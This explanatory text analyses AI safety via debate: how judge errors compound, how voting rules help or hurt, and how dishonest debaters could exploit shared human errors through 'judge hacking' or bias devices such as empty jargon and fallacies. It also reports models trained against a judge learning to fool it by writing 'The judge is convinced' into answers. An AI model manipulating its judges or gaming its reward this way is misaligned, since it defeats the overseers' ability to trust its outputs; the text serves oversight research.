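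Taking a majority vote among several judges makes a scheme more reliable if their errors are random and independent. Five such judges who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority 94% of the time. If each is right 95% of the time, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. In a scheme with twenty steps, using five of these more accurate judges per step instead of one raises the chance that every step is judged correctly from 36% to 98%, but it takes 100 judgments instead of 20.

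By the same calculation, majority voting makes an error more likely when most people share the mistake. If 80% of people get a question wrong, a majority of five is wrong 94% of the time, and a majority of fifteen 99.6% of the time. With majorities of five, one such question among the twenty steps lowers the chance of a fully correct set from 98% to about 6%.

A developer can't tell from average accuracy whether judges make errors independently or all make the same ones. Suppose two populations of judges are both right 95% of the time. In the first, each judge has a 5% chance of being wrong on any question, while in the second, all the judges are wrong on the same 5% of questions. With five judges per step, the first population gets 98% of twenty-step arguments right and the second gets 36%. An experimenter can tell the two apart only by giving several people the same questions. The disagreement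 among Ought's judges suggests that real populations fall in between.

### What a strict rule costs

Under "reject if any step fails", one negative verdict is enough to reject a claim. Suppose a true claim has twenty sound steps, a false one has nineteen sound steps and one bad step, and judges reject each sound step 5% of the time. The table shows the share of claims that each of four rules accepts, first when 5% of judges miss the bad step and then when 80% do.

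| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted, 5% miss the bad step | False claims accepted, 80% miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge per step, reject if any step fails | 36% | 2% | 30% |
| One judge per step, allow one failed step | 74% | 40% | 68% |
| Five judges per step, majority decides each step, reject if any fails | 98% | 0.1% | 92% |
| Five judges per step, any judge can reject the claim | 0.6% | almost 0% | 0.3% |

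With one judge per step, the strict rule accepts few false claims but rejects nearly two-thirds of true ones. Allowing one failed step doubles the number of true claims accepted, but it also multiplies the number of false claims accepted by about twenty, because a judge correctly rejecting the bad step is no longer enough to reject the whole claim.

A little algebra shows where the strict rule's protection comes from. Let a be the chance of rejecting a sound step and b the chance of accepting the bad one. With n steps, the rule accepts a true claim with probability (1 − a)<sup>n</sup> and a false one with probability b(1 − a)<sup>n−1</sup>. The ratio between them is

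(1 − a) / b,

which is 19 to 1 here, however many steps there are. All the discrimination comes from the verdict on the bad step. The other nineteen verdicts only add false alarms, which hit true and false claims equally. Splitting an argument more finely therefore pays off only if it makes the bad step easier to spot, or makes judges less likely to reject sound ones.

Majority voting improves both columns when errors are random. When most judges miss the bad step, it makes matters worse, because the one in five who noticed it is outvoted. Letting any judge reject the claim protects against this, but almost every true claim is then rejected too. The rule that worked best on Ought's data was a similar veto that counted a judge's estimate as a rejection only if it fell below 23%, so ordinary doubts did not block a claim.

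Judges may make one kind of error more often than the other. When model judges evaluated a proposed answer in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, at least 70% of their errors were false answers they had accepted in 14 of 20 test settings. Ought's judges were also too trusting. If judges reject only 2% of sound steps but accept 20% of bad ones, the strict rule accepts 67% of true claims and 14% of false ones. The ratio between those two rates drops from 19 to about 5.

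### Asking for fewer judgments

Debate can avoid compounding errors because the judge doesn't have to check every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate a judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation. The other, Bob, either accepts her work or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step.

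In their model, the computation is a circuit of simple logic gates, each with two inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the judge needs at most

log<sub>2</sub>(s) + 3

bits: log<sub>2</sub>(s) to read which gate Bob pointed to, one for the output Alice claimed, and two for its inputs. For a circuit of a million gates, that is 23 bits, and 20 of them are just an address. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit.

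Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge must read needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, they estimate around 20. The number can't go much lower, because a judge needs at least log<sub>2</sub>(n) bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the input, and choosing at random what to read saves at most a few. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes an earlier result about the number of human judgments, which can stay constant however much computation the problem takes. The honest debater has to do only slightly more work than solving the problem requires.

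This would reduce the number of human judgments in the twenty-step argument from twenty to one and raise accuracy from 36% to 95%. The developer could also use the 100 judgments from the earlier example on a single step, which would nearly eliminate random error.

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge is a fixed procedure that never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when debaters have limited computing power or the check requires a human value judgment, and whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts.

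The assumption about the judge matters most here, because debate replaces many verdicts that all have to be right with one verdict, on a step chosen by Bob, who may be dishonest. Suppose Alice's argument is sound and has 1,000 steps, and people wrongly reject 1% of sound steps. If those errors are random, Bob can't predict them, and asking several judges corrects them. If they are systematic, Bob wins the debate whenever he points to one of the roughly ten steps that people wrongly reject.

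### When one wrong verdict decides the debate

In a recursive debate, such as the one about counting primes, a person's answer to one small question decides the whole dispute. Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata analyze the effect of human error in such debates in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that majority voting doesn't correct an error that most jurors share, however large the jury. Voudouris and colleagues also argue that a scheme has to withstand the worst claim a debater can steer the debate toward, which is much harder than doing well on an average claim.

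Even in a modest tree, the average error rate can be much lower than the worst-case rate. If each question is split in two for ten rounds, there are 1,024 final questions. If people systematically misjudge 1% of these, or about ten, a debate that ends at a randomly chosen question will go wrong about 1% of the time. But a dishonest debater who can steer the debate to any one of those ten will win every time. An honest opponent can sometimes prevent this because she also influences which part they discuss next, so the result depends on the tree's structure as well as the number of errors.

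Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that diverse juries could reduce the problem. Suppose three groups of judges each misjudge 1% of questions, independently of one another. The majority is then wrong only when at least two groups misjudge the same question, which happens on about 0.03% of questions. In the tree with 1,024 final questions, the expected number of exploitable ones falls from ten to 0.3. A tree with 100,000 final questions would still have about 30. Errors that come from being human, such as the effects of wording on both philosophers and other academics, would overlap far more than this calculation assumes.

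Debaters can also steer a judge by how they argue. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read an AI debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. The participants had not read the story, which reveals the true culprit. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a technique aimed at a human bias. Some speeches had technical jargon that added nothing, some contained logical fallacies, some were longer, and some repositioned information to anchor the reader's judgment.

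On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues gave the devices to the side accusing the culprit as often as to the side accusing an innocent suspect, so being right does not explain the shift. Estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have been legitimate.

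A shift of this size matters most on close questions. Suppose 101 independent judges each have an even chance of choosing either side. If the device raises each judge's chance of choosing the side that uses it by 8.6 percentage points, that side wins the vote about 96% of the time. However, only one side used a device in each debate. Two trained debaters would probably both use them, and the effects might partly cancel. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues had searched only lightly for effective manipulations, and nobody had optimized the device against people. They kept a debate if the device changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way.

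### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a computation too large to run in full. In the full computation, people would answer the questions on every branch instead of choosing which branch to follow. Safety then requires that the full computation give a safe answer, even if the computation is slightly disturbed, and that training lead the debaters to that answer. Shared human biases can prevent the first requirement from being met, even before debate begins. Irving gives the example of AI systems doing safety research, where people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

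His 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a way to tolerate some of these errors. The post represents the people in a scheme as a function H, which takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer, since people don't always answer the same way. Asking the same question repeatedly can remove the random variation. If H is systematically wrong about a question, the scheme has to avoid the error by asking different questions.

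Nobody can list all the questions that people get wrong, so the model makes a weaker assumption. Let μ be a probability distribution over questions, which says how often each one comes up, and let ε be a small number such as 0.01. The assumption is that

Pr<sub>x∼μ</sub>[H is wrong about x] ≤ ε.

If someone draws a question x from μ, the chance that people are wrong about it is at most ε. The errors can be on any questions.

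In the debate, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob argues that it is false. An extra rule lets Bob choose a set of questions before the debate starts and replace the human answer to any of them with any answer he likes. The only restriction is that a question drawn from μ must have a probability of at most ε of being in his set.

If Alice wins no matter which answers Bob changes, up to a fraction ε of the questions, then her claim doesn't depend on the human errors. People get at most a fraction ε of the questions wrong, so Bob could have chosen exactly those questions and corrected the answers. Alice would still win, so her claim holds up under the correct answers. Neither debater has to know where the errors are for this reasoning to work, but it assumes that Bob plays perfectly.

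Suppose μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. If Alice's claim rests on a single chain of twenty steps, he needs to overwrite only one, and she loses even if every step is sound. If it rests on 201 separate questions and she needs only a majority of them, he can turn 100 against her, but she still wins by 101 to 100. If ε were 2%, he could overwrite 200 answers, and she would need 401 favorable answers to be sure of winning. Like prover-estimator debate, the rule favors claims with plenty of separate support and rejects true claims that depend on one delicate inference.

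Bob's set is too large to write down if there are many possible questions. As in cross-examination, the system therefore saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the system asks Cliff whether it belongs to the set, then resets him so that nothing carries over to the next question. To check that Cliff isn't claiming too much, the system samples questions from μ and counts how many he rejects, which takes no human time. If the limit is 1% and he rejects about 20 in a sample of 1,000, he is probably exceeding it.

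Cliff must decide in advance which answers he will reject, even for questions that come up much later, and Irving acknowledges that this could be very hard. Building the set gradually might be easier, but different parts of a debate can require the same answers, and Irving doesn't yet see how to divide the allowance between those parts. The rule's guarantees are also less clear when the debaters have limited computing power, because they can then use only sets with a short enough description.

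### Which questions the error rate describes

The model says little until someone chooses μ, which could cover either natural questions or the induced ones that trained debaters end up asking.

Suppose there are a million equally common natural questions and judges get 10,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. After training, the debaters ask the judges only 5,000 distinct questions, all from those 10,000. The judges' error rate is now 100%. If only half of the debaters' questions came from the 10,000, the judges' error rate would be at least 50%, and higher if they also got some of the other half wrong. A survey of natural questions would show a 1% error rate in both cases.

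Both choices of μ cause problems in this example. If the developer measures Bob's allowance on natural questions, the assumption about human error is true, but Bob may overwrite up to 10,000 answers. That is enough to overwrite the answers to all 5,000 questions in use, so Alice can't establish any claim unless she can rebuild her case from other questions. If the developer measures the allowance on the induced questions instead, Bob may overwrite only 50 answers, and Alice may be able to establish a claim. But the assumption that people are wrong about at most 1% of the questions is then badly false, and false claims can get through.

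For some topics, an honest Alice might be able to rebuild her case from other questions. Both debaters can find out from Cliff which answers Bob will overwrite, so she has a reason to steer toward familiar questions whose answers he has left alone. But in a debate about a new AI system's hidden objectives, there may be no way to make the case using questions that people ordinarily answer.

### Objections to the model

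Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose a value for ε. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can check, but many of the important questions have no ground truth to compare people's answers with.

Irving suggested two ways to choose ε. First, a developer can get more accurate answers to some questions by putting more resources into them, for example by giving a team of experts extra time. Comparing those answers with the ordinary judges' answers gives some idea of ε if the developer knows μ, though Irving concedes that μ is hard to know. Second, a developer could raise ε until the scheme stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving calls this less than amazing but expects people to use it for many safety settings.

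The first answer misses errors that the experts share. Suppose ordinary judges disagree with the expert team on 3% of questions and are wrong each time, and both groups give the same wrong answer on another 2%. The measured error rate is 3%, but the true rate is 5%. The second answer doesn't measure human error. If the scheme stops working at an ε of 2%, the developer would choose a value just below that, even if people were wrong on 5% of the questions, and the procedure wouldn't reveal the gap.

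Dai's other objection uses an analogy with the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program eventually stops or runs forever. No method can answer this for every program. In the analogy, an oracle that always answers correctly replaces the human judges, and Alice and Bob debate whether a particular program stops. If μ spreads its weight evenly over all programs, the ones relevant to this program are such a tiny fraction of the total that Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about all of them. Alice can then prove only what she could have proved without the oracle.

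Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob gets to choose his set after seeing the question. In the version with Cliff, Bob does, because the debate starts with the question and the system copies Bob afterwards. Irving replied about how to set ε but did not address the halting problem.

The analogy depends heavily on μ being spread evenly over a broad set of programs. If μ covers a million programs, 1,000 of them relevant, and ε is 1%, Bob can overwrite 10,000 answers, including all the relevant ones. If μ covers only the 1,000 relevant programs, he can overwrite ten, and Alice can win with an argument that tolerates ten wrong answers. The objection is therefore strong when errors are measured over a broad range of questions, but much weaker when they are measured only over the questions the debate uses.

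Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, argued that a single error rate is too simple for people. They make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or under stress, and their skills differ. Some of these conditions produce scattered errors, while manipulation produces errors in a direction the manipulator can predict. The model can account for this by treating the conditions as part of the question, so that "Is this step valid?" at the end of a long shift is a different question from the same words in the morning. An experiment with rested volunteers would then measure the wrong μ for tired judges, even if it used the right text.

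### What a test has to measure

A test of a scheme therefore has to measure how accurately people answer the questions they get from the trained scheme. Developers would first train the debaters, then record the questions that reach human judges and draw a sample. They would also need to know the correct answers and hide them from the judges, as in the debate trials. The judges should see the same arguments as in real use, with the same time limit, display and workload.

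Showing that ε is small takes a fairly large sample. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. So 300 correct verdicts in a row are just enough to conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the error rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Several people also have to answer each question so that the experimenters can separate random errors from shared ones. With five judges per question, 300 questions require 1,500 judgments. The experimenters also have to count accepted falsehoods and rejected truths separately, because the aggregation rule affects them differently.

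A test can meet all these conditions and still miss a weakness if its questions are so easy that debaters can't exploit the weakness. Irving says that experiments since OpenAI's physics debates have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. He wants more trials with human participants and new sets of questions that let dishonest debaters use such arguments.

The result also goes out of date as training continues. Brown-Cohen and Kenton summarize experiments from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), in which models trained against a model judge learned to fool it. Without an opponent, the model wrote remarks such as "The judge is convinced" into its answers. Adding an opponent reduced the problem. One reply from the opponent gave less protection when the judge was weaker, and a further rebuttal from the first debater made up for part of the difference. The judge's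 verdicts still grew less reliable as training went on. Human judges may stay reliable for longer or learn to recognize the tricks, but training the debaters further after a test changes the questions the judges face, so the developer has to sample those questions again.
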